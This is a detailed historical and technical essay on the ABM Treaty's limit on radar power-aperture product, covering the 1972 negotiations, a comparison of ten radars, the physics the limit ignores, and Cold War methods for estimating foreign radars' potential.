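A radar with a power-aperture product of fifty million could support long-range interception on its own. A country could have built such radars across its territory, called them air-defence radars, and had most of the part that takes longest to build in the nationwide missile defence the Americans feared. A limit of fifty million would have allowed this, though it would still have ruled out a radar the size of the PAR if the PAR's product was anything like a hundred times the MSR's.

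The second objection applies to any number, including three million. Under the mutual-agreement rule of 1971, the United States could have objected to a Soviet radar with a power-aperture product of two million. Once the two sides agreed on a ceiling, a radar below it was lawful unless it broke one of the general provisions about ABM capabilities and testing. The Americans gave up their veto over radars below the ceiling, which was worth doing only if the ceiling was low.

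The staff wrote that if they could not get an acceptable figure, they might drop the disputed definition and rely on a general exclusion of large radars "except for agreed purposes". They preferred leaving "large" undefined to accepting a definition that allowed radars with a power-aperture product of fifty million. But without a definition, the two governments would have had to argue about every radar that one of them considered large.

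### The last twelve days

On 14 May the Soviets offered a text that settled most of the missile-field question. It allowed each side two large radars there, "comparable in potential" to the American pair, and eighteen others. The Soviets proposed a joint statement for radars outside the ABM systems.

The first part gave the Soviet Union the equality missing from the March proposal. The United States would keep the PAR and the MSR, and the Soviet Union could match them if it built such a site. In exchange, both sides accepted a limit of twenty radars and gave up the circles at missile fields.

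The National Security Council staff told Nixon that the other eighteen radars would be "much smaller" than the large two. That was true compared with the PAR but not necessarily with the MSR, since each of the eighteen only had to fall below the MSR. Eighteen radars just below three million would have a combined product of nearly 54 million. They would have a shorter range than a single radar with that product, but together they could search about as much sky in a given time at that shorter range. Under the March figure of one million, their combined product would have been no more than 18 million.

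The second part, the joint statement, matched a procedure Nixon had already approved. In March he had told the delegation to propose that the two sides record their agreed interpretations in a public document, which the heads of delegation or their deputies would initial. The agreed statements, including the limit on OLPARs, took this form.

The size of the limit was still open in mid-May, when the staff briefed Nixon for the summit. The Americans were also holding back on radars because the Soviets would not say where their missile-field site would be, and the staff intended to withhold final agreement until they did. The Americans wanted the site east of the Urals, away from the populated part of the country, where defending missiles would do little to protect cities. Agreed Statement C eventually dealt with the matter by requiring at least 1,300 kilometres between the centres of a country's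 two ABM areas.

Both governments also had a deadline, since Brezhnev had made clear that he wanted to sign during Nixon's visit and the White House had planned the ceremony for 26 May. By that day the Soviets had accepted three million. The staff paper predates the settlement, so it cannot explain why they came down from fifty million. The exceptions in the final text may partly explain it, because they still allowed the Soviet Union to build very large radars for several official purposes. It could no longer build them for air defence or without giving a reason.

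The wording also avoids the argument of late April. Agreed Statement F gives the ceiling as a number and does not mention the MSR, so the limit can be applied without knowing how powerful the American radar is. The article on missile fields still depends on the MSR, but Agreed Statement B gives that radar a legal value. It would have made no legal difference if Soviet engineers had gone on believing that the real figure was fifty million. Fixing the number also prevented the United States from raising the general limit by making the MSR more powerful.

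### Physics or the American radar?

The choice of power-aperture product as the quantity to measure came from physics, but the figure of three million did not. In both the March instructions and the May staff paper, the limits on size are either round numbers or comparisons with the MSR. Neither document contains a calculation that derives a limit from a warhead, a detection range or an area to be defended.

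The Americans defined a "heavy" ICBM as they had used the MSR, by taking an existing weapon and rounding its size up a little. They wanted the definition in order to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light ICBMs with heavy ones. They proposed that a light missile be one no larger than the Soviet SS-11, or no larger than 70 cubic metres. The SS-11 had a volume of about 67 cubic metres, and the heavy SS-9 about 220. The Soviets never accepted this definition, and the United States had to issue its own statement of what it would regard as heavy.

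The wide gap between 67 and 220 was a natural place to draw the missile line. The staff described no comparable gap for radars. They did not list the power-aperture products of Soviet radars or show that three million fell between the harmless radars and the dangerous ones.

There is still a good argument for using the MSR as the benchmark. American engineers had designed it to guide interceptors, so a radar with a larger power-aperture product would have at least as much searching power as one known to be suitable for missile defence. The negotiators could use this benchmark without a theory about future warheads or interceptors. The Americans also knew the MSR's product exactly, since the radar was theirs.

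But the same argument can support a lower number. If the MSR was good enough for missile defence, so was any radar with the same power-aperture product, and Agreed Statement F permitted any number of those. To exclude every radar as useful as the MSR, the limit would have had to be below the MSR's product. In March the Americans had proposed a limit of one million for new radars at missile fields, where missile defence was legal. Oddly, they ended up allowing three times as much for radars in the rest of the country, where it was not. The reason may be that a lower limit would have restricted more radars with ordinary purposes, including American ones, although neither document mentions this.

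The MSR's size also depended on the rest of Safeguard, because its designers could leave the long-range search to the PARs. A limit based on the MSR's power-aperture product therefore did not account for how much help a radar of that size might get from other radars.

The equation does rule out fifty million, which was too high for a rule meant to keep a nationwide defence years away. It is much harder to choose between one million and three million on this basis, because in the example neither gives a lone radar enough time for long-range interception. Even ten million would have allowed only 82 seconds and required an interceptor that averaged nearly 4 kilometres per second. A negotiator could have defended any of these lower figures on technical grounds, but the MSR gave the two sides a reason to choose three million.

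## Which radars did the limit catch, and what did the product fail to measure?

The limit of three million falls in a wide gap among the ten radars with usable figures. Early-warning and intelligence radars exceeded it by factors of about 20 to 200, while ship and air-defence radars stayed well below it. The MSR, whose size the negotiators used to set the limit, is almost the only radar between the two groups. But power times area does not account for wavelength, resolution or computing, and some radars below the limit can do missile-defence work that much larger ones cannot.

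### Ten radars

Most figures in the table come from an appendix to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a critical study of American missile defence. Several of the radars work in the X band, at wavelengths of about 3 centimetres. Their antennas consist of thousands of small transmitter modules, and *Ballistic-Missile Defense*, a 2012 analysis of X-band radars, estimates their power by multiplying the number of modules by the likely output of each. The figures for Fan Song, a Soviet radar that guided anti-aircraft missiles, follow from data in the 1971 *Aviation Week & Space Technology* article *Soviet Radars Disclose Clues to Doctrine*.

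In the table, "official" means a government document gives the power or the product, "published" means the power comes from technical literature, and "estimated" means someone inferred the power.

| Radar | Mean power | Antenna area | Product | Multiple of the limit | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobra Dane, intelligence | 920 kW | 660 m² | 607 million | 202 | Published | Union of Concerned Scientists |
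| BMEWS phased arrays, early warning | 255 kW | 515 m² | 131 million | 44 | Published | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Pave Paws, early warning | 145 kW | 384 m² | 56 million | 19 | Official power | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| SBX, sea-based missile defence | 91 kW | 249 m² | 23 million | 7.5 | Estimated power | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| MSR, missile defence | 230 kW (implied) | 13 m² | 3 million | 1 | Official product | Agreed Statement B; area from Johnson |
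| AN/TPY-2, mobile missile defence | 81 kW | 9.2 m² | 750,000 | 0.25 | Estimated power | *Ballistic-Missile Defense* |
| Aegis SPY-1D, ship defence | 40 kW (implied) | 12 m² | 485,000 | 0.16 | Official product | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| Aegis SPY-1A, ship defence | 32 kW | 12 m² | 380,000 | 0.13 | Published power, estimated area | Union of Concerned Scientists |
| THAAD trial radar, mobile missile defence | 30 kW | 9.2 m² | 280,000 | 0.09 | Estimated power | *Ballistic-Missile Defense* |
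| Fan Song E, air defence | up to 3.7 kW | about 1 m² | up to 4,000 | 0.001 | Estimated | Aviation Week & Space Technology |

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is an American system against shorter-range missiles, and the AN/TPY-2 is its production radar. The TPY-2 and the SBX entered service after the treaty ended.

Fan Song E had a peak power of 1.5 million watts and sent up to 2,070 pulses a second, each lasting at most 1.2 microseconds, so its average power was at most about 3,700 watts. Its beam measured roughly 1.5 by 7.5 degrees at a wavelength of 6 centimetres, which implies an antenna of about one square metre. It scanned mechanically, so the limit would not have covered it at any size.

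The Aegis radar shows why the treaty's word "emitted" matters. A reference book lists the later of its two versions with a mean power of 58 kilowatts, which would give a product of about 700,000, but the official product is 485,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that the book gives the transmitter's output before losses on the way to the antenna, and that the effective antenna area is also smaller than 12 square metres.

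The PAR has no row because its mean power is missing, but it was certainly above the limit. *Chapter 8. Perimeter Acquisition Radar*, from the Bell Laboratories history of Safeguard, gives its peak power as several megawatts and describes its duty cycle as unusually high. Its antenna was about 100 times the size of the MSR's, or some 1,300 square metres. With that area, a mean power of about 2,300 watts would have reached the limit of three million watt-square metres.

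The evidence on the large Soviet radars is less direct. Bellingcat's *Russian Radars Started Active Combat Duty in 2014* (2015) gives the reported electricity consumption of two early-warning types: 50 megawatts for the Daryal, the type at Pechora in northern Russia, and 2 megawatts for the Dnepr, a later version of Hen House. The radars emit less power than they consume. Military Periscope's *Hen Roost LPAR* describes separate transmitting and receiving faces, each 91 metres long, on the large arrays that supplemented Hen House. If a Daryal emitted only 1% of its 50 megawatts from a face 91 metres long and 10 metres high, its product would still be 455 million. A Dnepr that emitted a tenth of its 2 megawatts would reach the limit with an antenna of 15 square metres, slightly larger than the MSR's.

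The general limit did not apply to the radars of the Moscow missile defence, and their power-aperture product would have been hard to agree on. According to Air Power Australia, the Dunai radars, which included Dog House, used separate arrays for sending and receiving, so the product would have depended on which array's area was used.

The large radars in the table were lawful only under an exception, and several obviously qualified for one. Cobra Dane, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, mainly collected intelligence on Soviet missile tests, which fits the exception for verification. Pave Paws gave early warning. In *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora*, the CIA noted that the treaty permitted the Pechora radar because it stood on the Soviet periphery and faced outward.

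### The gap around three million

Pave Paws had a power-aperture product about 115 times that of the Aegis SPY-1D, and the only treaty-era radar between them in the table is the MSR. Including the later SBX and TPY-2 shrinks the gap to about 30 to 1. Any limit from one million to twenty million would have divided the other nine radars in the same way. The move from one million to three million therefore made little difference for radars of these kinds, although a later Aegis version, the SPY-1D(V), may have come close to the lower figure.

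Had the limit been 50 million, the Soviet figure for the MSR, Pave Paws would have exceeded it by only 11%, and only with one face at maximum power. Each of its two faces normally transmitted 18% of the time, and one could reach 25% only if the other dropped to 11%. At 18%, a face had a mean power of about 105 kilowatts and a product of about 40 million. If normal operating power counted, the radar would have been under the limit, and the United States could have put one anywhere in the country and called it an air-defence radar.

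The gap does not prove that the negotiators chose a good limit. Nine of the ten radars are American, and most entered service after 1972. Designers who knew the limit had a reason to stay below it or to build for one of the excepted purposes, so the treaty may have helped create the gap.

The MSR's history gives some engineering support for a limit of this size. According to *Chapter 7. Missile Site Radar*, also from the Bell Laboratories history, the MSR was first planned as a short-range tracking radar to work alongside a much larger one. In 1965 the designers decided that it should be able to operate alone and track many more targets and interceptors. This required five times the mean power, among other changes. If the antenna stayed the same size, the product rose from about 600,000, which is close to the Aegis radars, to three million. Three million was therefore roughly what Bell Laboratories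 thought a radar needed to manage a local defence without a larger partner.

However, the gap in size does not separate missile-defence radars from the rest. The TPY-2 can guide interceptors even though its power-aperture product is a quarter of the limit. Pave Paws, at 19 times the limit, originally could not support an interception. The Pentagon, quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, said this was because early-warning radars did not track each missile for long enough or measure its path accurately enough.

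### Tracking depends on wavelength

Wavelength cancels out of the search equation only because a searching radar has many beam positions to cover. A tracking radar starts with an approximate target position and can point the beam there for a chosen time τ, so it keeps the full benefit of a narrower beam.

The signal-to-noise ratio is then the one for a single beam position, from the step before the wavelength cancels:

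S/N = P A² s τ / (4π λ² k T L R⁴)

If the target, range, time on target and receiver quality stay the same, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to P A² / λ².

Agreed Statement F treats two radars with the same power and antenna area as equal, even if their wavelengths differ. If one operates at 0.70 metres, like Pave Paws, and the other at 0.03 metres, like the TPY-2, the second has a tracking signal (0.70 / 0.03)², or about 540, times as strong. Range varies with the fourth root of the signal ratio, so the shorter wavelength gives about 4.8 times the tracking range.

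The product also doesn't reflect the full effect of antenna area on tracking. A radar with 100 kilowatts of power and 30 square metres of antenna has a product of three million watt-square metres, the same as one with 10 kilowatts and 300 square metres. At the same wavelength, the second gets ten times the tracking signal because the signal is proportional to power times the square of the area.

The figure of 540 assumes that the warhead reflects both wavelengths equally well, which it usually does not. Johnson points out that if the cross-section of a cone seen nose-on grows with the square of the wavelength, wavelength has no effect on tracking. Published estimates fall between these extremes. The Union of Concerned Scientists uses a warhead cross-section of 0.2 square metres at the wavelength of Pave Paws and quotes an estimate for the TPY-2 that assumes 0.01. With those values, the short-wave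 radar's advantage in tracking falls from 540-fold to about 27-fold, while the long-wave radar is 20 times as good at searching because the warhead's cross-section is 20 times as large at its wavelength. Two radars with identical potential could therefore differ by a factor of 20 or more in either direction, depending on the task.

Tracking also requires more than a stronger echo. The radar must locate the warhead for an interceptor, and it measures direction to within some fraction of its beam's width. At 1,000 kilometres, the Pave Paws beam is about 38 kilometres wide. The TPY-2's beam is about 7 kilometres by 16, although its antenna has only a fortieth of the area.

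The treaty's defenders could reply that a target must be found before a radar can track it. Taken at face value, the SBX's antenna area gives it about 125 times the tracking signal of Pave Paws from a target of the same cross-section, with less than half the product of Pave Paws. But its designers optimised it for precise tracking and for telling objects apart, and the Union of Concerned Scientists contrasts it with the more general-purpose TPY-2. A defence that had only the SBX would have trouble finding the warheads. The reply was a good one in 1972, because the only way to find a warhead at long range was usually another large radar, which the limit also covered. It became weaker as other sensors took over part of the search.

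### Telling warheads from decoys

Above the atmosphere, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround each warhead with decoys. The defender then has to pick out the warhead, which engineers call discrimination. One requirement is range resolution, the smallest distance along the line of sight at which the radar can separate two objects.

Range resolution depends on bandwidth, the spread of frequencies in a pulse. A radar with bandwidth B can separate echoes that arrive about 1/B seconds apart. The signal travels out and back, so this delay corresponds to a distance of c/(2B), where c is the speed of light. A bandwidth of one megahertz gives a resolution of 150 metres, and 30 megahertz gives 5 metres. The resolution of real radars is slightly worse. The figures below are from the Union of Concerned Scientists.

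| Radar | Multiple of the limit | Bandwidth | Range resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pave Paws, as built (tracking) | 19 | 1 MHz | 150 m at best |
| BMEWS radar at Thule, as built (tracking) | 44 | 10 MHz | 15 m at best |
| Pave Paws and BMEWS, upgraded | 19 to 44 | 10 to 30 MHz | 5 to 15 m at best |
| Cobra Dane, wideband mode | 202 | 200 MHz | 1.1 m |
| Aegis SPY-1, after upgrades | about 0.2 | 300 to 400 MHz | about 0.5 to 1 m |
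| AN/TPY-2 | 0.25 | about 1,000 MHz | 0.25 m or better |

A resolution of 5 metres is coarser than the length of a warhead. Even after their upgrades, the early-warning radars can sort objects only into threatening and non-threatening. The US government's audit office wrote in 2004 that they would classify debris as harmless but a replica of a warhead as a threat. The TPY-2, by contrast, can distinguish features on a single object. Pave Paws's longer wavelength contributes to the problem because the radar can use only the 30 megahertz between 420 and 450 megahertz, while the X band is 4,000 megahertz wide.

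Cobra Dane is a large radar that also has good resolution, but only within about 22 degrees of the direction it faces. Many missiles flying from North Korea to the American west coast would never enter that cone. Ranking radars by their power-aperture product therefore puts them in almost random order of their ability to tell warheads from decoys.

This was less damaging in 1972 than it looks today, because Safeguard could also let the atmosphere separate decoys from warheads. Johnson explains that the short-range Sprint interceptor attacked warheads after re-entry, when air resistance had already separated them from lighter objects. That method works only close to the target, so it suits defending missile silos better than defending a country. A nationwide defence would have had to intercept above the atmosphere, which required both discrimination and long-range search, and the limit made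 only the search harder.

A separate limit on bandwidth would have been difficult to enforce. The upgrade to the early-warning radars increased their bandwidth with a new receiver and signal generator inside the existing buildings, and the radars stayed within their old frequency range.

### Computers

By 1970, few people doubted that one missile could hit another. According to Johnson, the dispute was about whether a defence could cope if it had to manage tens or hundreds of interceptions almost at once while tracking hundreds or thousands of objects. That depended on computers as much as on the radar. At the MSR alone, the equipment that translated the computer's instructions into radar signals contained about 110,000 integrated-circuit packages, according to *Chapter 7. Missile Site Radar*.

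The product measures none of this. The treaty's defenders reasonably answered that a computer can add up the echoes from many pulses but cannot increase the energy that comes back. Better software will not enable a radar to detect a warhead at 1,000 kilometres if the radar is too weak to do so in the time available. But this answer fails for the many radars that were strong enough for more demanding work than their computers allowed.

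The American early-warning radars are the clearest case of a change in capability that the power-aperture product did not measure. After the treaty ended, the United States brought Pave Paws and BMEWS radars into its national missile defence, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Engineers replaced computers, displays, communications equipment and the receivers, and reused about 80% of the equipment on the sites. The Pentagon stated that the mean power, antenna patterns and frequencies would not change, so measuring the product before and after the upgrade would have shown no difference. But the radars had to meet new requirements. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the original radars had to detect objects the size of a rocket's fuel tank with moderate probability. The upgraded ones had to detect objects the size of a warhead with high probability, using cues from the wider system,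 and track them well enough to support the launch and flight of interceptors.

Cobra Dane needed even less work. Its upgrade was mainly software and a new communications link, and none of the existing hardware changed. In a September 2005 test, its data supplied a firing solution for the missile-defence system, although no interceptor took part.

Software can also change the range of a single radar. The TPY-2 uses the same hardware in two modes, one for guiding interceptors and another for watching missiles shortly after launch. South Korean press reports gave a range of about 600 kilometres in the first mode and 1,800 to 2,000 in the second. Most of the difference comes from how long the radar dwells on each target, and some may come from the larger cross-section of a missile whose engine is still burning. A crew can switch between the modes in eight hours or less. According to search theory,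 a radar with a fixed power-aperture product can gain range this way only by searching less sky or following fewer objects, which is a good trade for an operator who knows where to look.

### Nuclear explosions

Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so its radars had to work amid the defence's own explosions. A nuclear burst strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, creating a layer that absorbs and bends radio waves, an effect engineers call blackout. Johnson writes that such effects generally weaken with the square of the frequency. By that rule, they would be about 540 times weaker at a wavelength of 0.03 metres than at 0.70 metres.

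*Chapter 8. Perimeter Acquisition Radar* describes the original plan for the PAR as an early-warning radar, without protection against blast, that would operate at very high frequency (VHF), with wavelengths of more than a metre. In 1967 the planners gave it the job of tracking warheads for the long-range Spartan interceptor. They moved it to the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, which has shorter waves, because blackout was much less severe there. Warheads reflect those waves less strongly, so the transmitter needed four times the power.

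For a given receiving antenna, the change from VHF to UHF quadrupled the product. The two designs would have searched about equally well in peacetime, but in a nuclear war the VHF radar might have stopped detecting targets while the UHF one continued to work. The product was therefore higher for the more capable radar, but only because the ability to keep working happened to require extra power.

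The power-aperture product does not measure physical protection. The PAR's building contained about 7,700 tonnes of reinforcing steel and 44,000 cubic metres of concrete, and its array was designed to withstand blast and heat. Military Periscope says that the large Soviet arrays reportedly had limited resistance to electromagnetic pulse, the surge of current that a nuclear explosion induces in electronics. A Soviet early-warning radar and a PAR with the same product would therefore have differed greatly in their usefulness in a battle.

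The power-aperture product did not measure how well a radar was protected, so the limit was stricter than necessary for fragile radars. That was a tolerable mistake in a rule about warning time, because a state could plan to harden a site later or might expect a light attack with few explosions. It became less tolerable for the radars' owners as the United States moved to interceptors that destroy a warhead by collision. Without nuclear interceptors, a defence no longer blinds its own radars, so a fragile radar is more useful than it would have been in 1972.

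### Help from other sensors

A radar that receives a cue, or advance information about where a target will appear, does not have to search the whole sky. In the search equation, reducing the area to be searched has the same effect as increasing the power-aperture product. Cueing was the most serious omission from the definition, because the cue can come from a sensor that the limit does not cover.

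These estimates for the TPY-2 use the inputs of the illustrative radar from the earlier section on the search equation, except for a cross-section of 0.01 square metres to suit the TPY-2's short wavelength. If the radar has to search one steradian in ten seconds, it finds the warhead at about 260 kilometres. If another sensor narrows the search to a patch 5 degrees square, the range rises to about 870 kilometres. To match that range without a cue, the radar would need about 130 times the power-aperture product, or nearly 100 million.

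Safeguard already worked this way, with the PAR finding warheads for the MSR. Under the treaty's logic, limiting the large radar kept the small ones from being much use outside their local area. Early-warning satellites, which both superpowers built, weakened that logic because they detect missile launches from orbit and have no power-aperture product in the relevant sense. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) treats the satellites as one of the two main parts of the Soviet network, alongside the radars.

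A radar's position also helps, because a radar near the launch site can observe the whole missile, which reflects far more than the warhead does. The Union of Concerned Scientists, scaling up from a published claim about golf-ball-sized targets, estimates that an Aegis radar could track a rocket's final stage at 740 kilometres or more but a warhead at only about 310. A forward radar can pass its data to interceptors elsewhere. American ships gained the ability to launch interceptors using data from another ship or from a TPY-2 radar. A co-chair of a National Academy of Sciences study said in 2012 that, for the defence of Europe, X-band radars would supply the tracking data and the Aegis radar would only communicate with the interceptor.

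Still, a small radar can search only a small area. The area that a radar can search grows with the square root of its power-aperture product and of the target's radar cross-section. By that measure, it would take about 39 TPY-2s to search for warheads over the area that one face of Pave Paws covers, and the United States planned in 2016 to own twelve. At $180 to $190 million each, 39 would cost about $7 billion.

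Defending large areas against missiles has also continued to require long-range search. When American planners turned in the late 1960s from defending individual cities to defending large areas against light attacks, they required "a much different kind of sensor", which became the PAR, according to *Chapter 2. Nike-X System*. Decades later, even with far better computers and satellites, the core radars of the American national defence were still Cobra Dane and the upgraded Pave Paws and BMEWS arrays, whose power-aperture products were 19 to 202 times the old limit. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2011 that the Aegis radar was inadequate for the planned defence of Europe and that the mission needed radars with much longer range.

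The US Navy reached a similar view of its own ships. Its replacement for the Aegis radar was meant to get 32 times the signal-to-noise ratio from the same target. One internal review called that only marginally adequate, and another study called for a factor of about 1,000, which would have required an antenna too large for the ship. The SPY-1D's power-aperture product would need to grow only about sixfold to pass the treaty limit of three million watt-square metres.

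So the product did identify the radars that a nationwide defence would need most. In the American case, the weakness was the list of exceptions, which had allowed those radars for other purposes. New computers later made them useful for missile defence.

### Testing, mobility and time

Other articles of the treaty covered some of what the power-aperture product missed. Article VI(a), which barred giving ABM capabilities to non-ABM radars, would have prohibited the Pave Paws upgrade. Article V, which barred sea-based and mobile ABM systems, would have prohibited a sea-based ABM radar like the SBX and the use of the TPY-2 in a national defence.

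These rules worked best when a radar's purpose was clear from its form. In 1971, Aviation Week & Space Technology reported that most Soviet ground radars could be moved by truck or van, the main exceptions being those for missile defence and space tracking. A mobile radar was therefore probably for air defence, and probably too weak to matter. Fan Song, one such radar, could track about six targets and guide three missiles at once.

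By the 1990s a mobile radar could serve in a missile defence, and Article V's ban on mobility applied only if the radar's target counted as a strategic missile. THAAD was officially meant for shorter-range missiles, so its radar fell outside the ban as long as the parties accepted that description. The two governments tried to settle the boundary between strategic and shorter-range missile defence in agreements they signed in 1997. The ban on testing in an ABM mode was still somewhat effective, because a state cannot be confident that a radar works against strategic missiles if it never tests it against them. The ban on giving a radar new capabilities was less effective, since the decisive change might be a software update.

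The reply that a capable radar takes years to build in the open weakened the most, and it had a partial exception even in 1970. *Chapter 7. Missile Site Radar* records that the designers modified the MSR's building to accept a larger antenna. With the main construction already complete, crews could have installed it by removing a ring around the existing antenna.

Solid-state radars were much easier to mass-produce and deploy. Each full-size THAAD radar contains 25,344 transmitter modules. *Ballistic-Missile Defense* reports that in 1994 Raytheon, the manufacturer, expected to reach a peak output of about 5,900 modules a month, enough for one radar every four to five months. A complete TPY-2 later took about 30 months to build, but several could be built indoors at the same time. An aircraft can carry the finished radar to a site, where a crew can have it working within four hours.

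## How could one side estimate the potential of the other side's radar?

Each side had to estimate the power and antenna area of the other's radars from outside. Area was easier to estimate, because a reconnaissance satellite could photograph a large antenna during construction, years before it transmitted anything. Photographs gave only a rough idea of mean power, which neither side could measure well until the other's radar began transmitting. This uncertainty hardly mattered for the largest radars, because an antenna of their size exceeds the limit at almost any useful power, but mean power determined whether a small radar exceeded the limit.

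### Area from photographs

An analyst who knows a camera's focal length and its distance from the ground can convert lengths on a photograph into lengths on the ground, and so measure the width of a radar's face. The analyst can calculate the height from the shadow. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a building 37 metres high casts a shadow about 64 metres long on level ground. The analyst can calculate the tilt from how far the top edge of the face lies behind the bottom edge. For a face 37 metres high, that distance is about 13.5 metres if the face leans back 20 degrees from the vertical and about 17 metres if it leans back 25 degrees.

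The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), an American analysis of reconnaissance photographs, gives measurements of the radar near Krasnoyarsk. The transmitter and receiver were in separate buildings 840 metres apart. The transmitter was 45 metres long and 37 metres high. The receiver was 95 metres long, and the analysts expected it to reach a height of 86 metres, the same as three similar receivers elsewhere. Both antennas leaned back 20 degrees.

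Because the radar's faces lean, each is slightly longer along its slope than it is tall. The transmitter's face measured about 45 by 39 metres, or 1,770 square metres, and the receiver's had an area of about 8,700 square metres. These areas are upper bounds, since the radiating elements may not have covered the whole wall. A mean power of 1.7 kilowatts is enough to reach the treaty's limit of three million watt-square metres using the transmitter's area, or 350 watts using the receiver's. For a radar of this size, the choice of area doesn't change whether it exceeds the limit.

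Small measurement errors have little effect on the estimated range. If an analyst overestimates both sides of a radar's face by 5%, the calculated area is about 10% too large and the calculated range about 2.5% too long.

Sometimes the analysts had a photograph from the ground but no scale. In *Engineering in the CIA*, Poteat recalls that he and his colleagues needed the exact size of the antenna of Tall King, a Soviet early-warning radar for air defence. A military attaché had photographed one in East Germany on a small brick base. The engineers found out which factory had made the bricks and asked the CIA's clandestine service to steal one, so that they could use its size to work out the scale of the photograph.

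Analysts could measure a radar from satellite images only after they had found it. American analysts identified the Krasnoyarsk radar in July 1983, when its transmitter modules already covered about three-quarters of the antenna's height. By comparing it with similar radars, the National Photographic Interpretation Center estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier. It expected the exterior to be complete by 1986. By these estimates, the United States found the radar about three years before its exterior would be finished, although construction would take more than five years in total.

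### Wavelength from the elements

If the elements of a phased array are visible, their spacing gives a clue to the wavelength. When elements stand too far apart, their waves combine into a second strong beam in an unwanted direction. To steer a beam up to an angle θ away from straight ahead without this happening, a designer using a regular grid keeps the spacing d within

d ≤ λ / (1 + sin θ)

For a beam that steers up to 45 degrees, the elements can be at most 0.59 wavelengths apart. Each element costs money, so designers have little reason to pack them much more tightly, and the wavelength is usually between 1.7 and 2 times the spacing.

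The MSR had about 5,000 elements on each face, according to the Bell Laboratories chapter *Missile Site Radar*. Each face had an area of 13 square metres, so each element took up about 26 square centimetres. That implies a spacing of about 5 centimetres and a wavelength of roughly 9 to 10 centimetres. A satellite would have needed extremely sharp images to measure that spacing. Soviet early-warning radars worked at much longer wavelengths, so their elements were about a metre apart.

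A radar's elements were easiest to see during construction, since a protective cover can hide them once the radar is finished. A CIA imagery report on Moscow's Dog House radar describes several layers on a steel frame, with ten-foot (three-metre) square blocks set diagonally over rod-like vertical elements. An analyst still had to work out which layer radiated before using its dimensions to estimate a wavelength.

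The treaty's product ignores wavelength, but an eavesdropper needs it to turn a measured signal into a power-aperture product.

### Power from photographs and catalogues

One side could use photographs of the radar's support buildings to estimate an upper limit on its power. A radar cannot emit more power than its electricity supply provides, and the size of the substation's transformers suggests the capacity of that supply. But the same supply also runs the computers, receivers, pumps and lighting, and engineers may install spare capacity, so the radar's actual power may be below this limit.

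Cooling equipment is also an ambiguous guide to a radar's power. If a transmitter turns a quarter of its electricity into radio waves, it produces 3 megawatts of heat for every megawatt it emits. If it turns half into radio waves, it produces only 1 megawatt of heat per megawatt emitted. A plant that can remove 3 megawatts of heat could therefore serve a radar that emits 1 megawatt or one that emits 3.

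The size of the transmitter building is no better guide. The transmitter at Krasnoyarsk was only two-thirds as high as the one at Pechora, which suggests fewer modules and less power, but the National Photographic Interpretation Center expected the support facilities, including the substation and the cooling plant, to be about the same as Pechora's. The modules may have been more powerful, or the builders may have reused a standard design for the support buildings, but photographs could not show which.

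Such estimates could be badly wrong, as the CIA found with an air-defence radar called Bar Lock. Nance (1968), in *Quality ELINT*, an article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, reports estimates, based largely on photographs, of up to 5 megawatts of peak power for each of the radar's five transmitters. In 1958 the CIA put measuring equipment on a C-119 transport aircraft and flew it along the air corridors to Berlin, within range of Bar Lock radars in East Germany. The equipment was crude, but it indicated slightly less than one megawatt per transmitter, which other sources later confirmed. By 1971 *Aviation Week & Space Technology* had published a figure of about one megawatt per beam.

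At its highest, the photographic estimate was more than five times too large. Range depends on the fourth root of this figure, so a fivefold error still overstates range by 50%.

Analysts could also find clues in Soviet technical literature, sometimes before a radar existed. In *Crystal Balls and Glass Bottles*, also a CIA article, Gray explains that the Soviet Union kept its radars secret but published specifications for many of the tubes that generated their pulses. Large tubes like these had almost no other use. Two from 1958 and 1959 were water-cooled and had long pulses and much higher average power than their predecessor. By early 1963, the CIA's analysts could foresee large fixed radars with high average power, operating between 150 and 200 megahertz.

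The operational Hen House sites began transmitting in 1967, and their signals matched the forecast. The radars operated at 154 to 162 megahertz, a wavelength of about 1.9 metres. One group transmitted 2.7% of the time and the other 5%, close to the duty cycles of 3% and 5% that the catalogue listed for the two tubes. American experts had told the analysts that the Soviets could not be planning such radars, because nuclear explosions black out radar at low frequencies.

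However, a catalogue gives the power of one tube, and the radar's total power depends on how many tubes it uses. Gray also warned that predictions of particular systems would usually fail, and his article describes the ones that succeeded.

### Power from the signal

When a radar transmits, an eavesdropper can measure S, the power per square metre reaching the receiver during a pulse. If the receiver is in the centre of the beam at a distance R, the radar's peak power multiplied by its antenna gain is 4πR²S.

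This product alone does not reveal the power, because a weak transmitter with a large antenna can produce the same S as a strong transmitter with a small one. But the treaty's potential multiplies power by area, and the two unknowns combine in just the right way. The gain equals 4πA/λ², so the peak power multiplied by the area is R²Sλ². Multiplying by the duty cycle d converts peak power to mean power:

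P A = d S R² λ²

An observer who can measure everything on the right side of the formula can therefore calculate the potential without knowing the radar's power or area. The hypothetical radar from the earlier sections, with pulses of 5 million watts, a duty cycle of 1%, a face of 60 square metres and a wavelength of 10 centimetres, would produce about 0.75 watts per square metre at 200 kilometres. The formula gives 0.01 × 0.75 × 200,000² × 0.1², which is three million.

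The duty cycle is the pulse length multiplied by the number of pulses per second, and both are easy to record. Aviation Week & Space Technology reported that Bar Lock emitted 375 pulses a second, each lasting at most 3.1 microseconds, which implies a duty cycle of about 0.12%. At that duty cycle, a beam with a peak power of one megawatt has a mean power of just under 1.2 kilowatts.

The formula uses the effective area of the transmitting antenna, so it understates the potential of a radar like Krasnoyarsk if potential should be calculated from the larger receiving antenna. It also gives the potential at which the radar is operating on the day of the measurement, which may be less than the radar can sustain.

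The hardest quantity to measure was S. The aircraft had to fly through the main beam, and its crew had to know exactly how strongly their antenna responded from each direction as the aircraft rolled and turned. The aircraft's metal distorted that response. Nance describes how engineers mounted mock-ups of complete nose sections and wingtips on a test range to look for places where an antenna would respond evenly. They found none that worked below 1,000 megahertz, where Hen House operated, so they put the antenna in a small winged body that an RC-135 aircraft towed on a cable.

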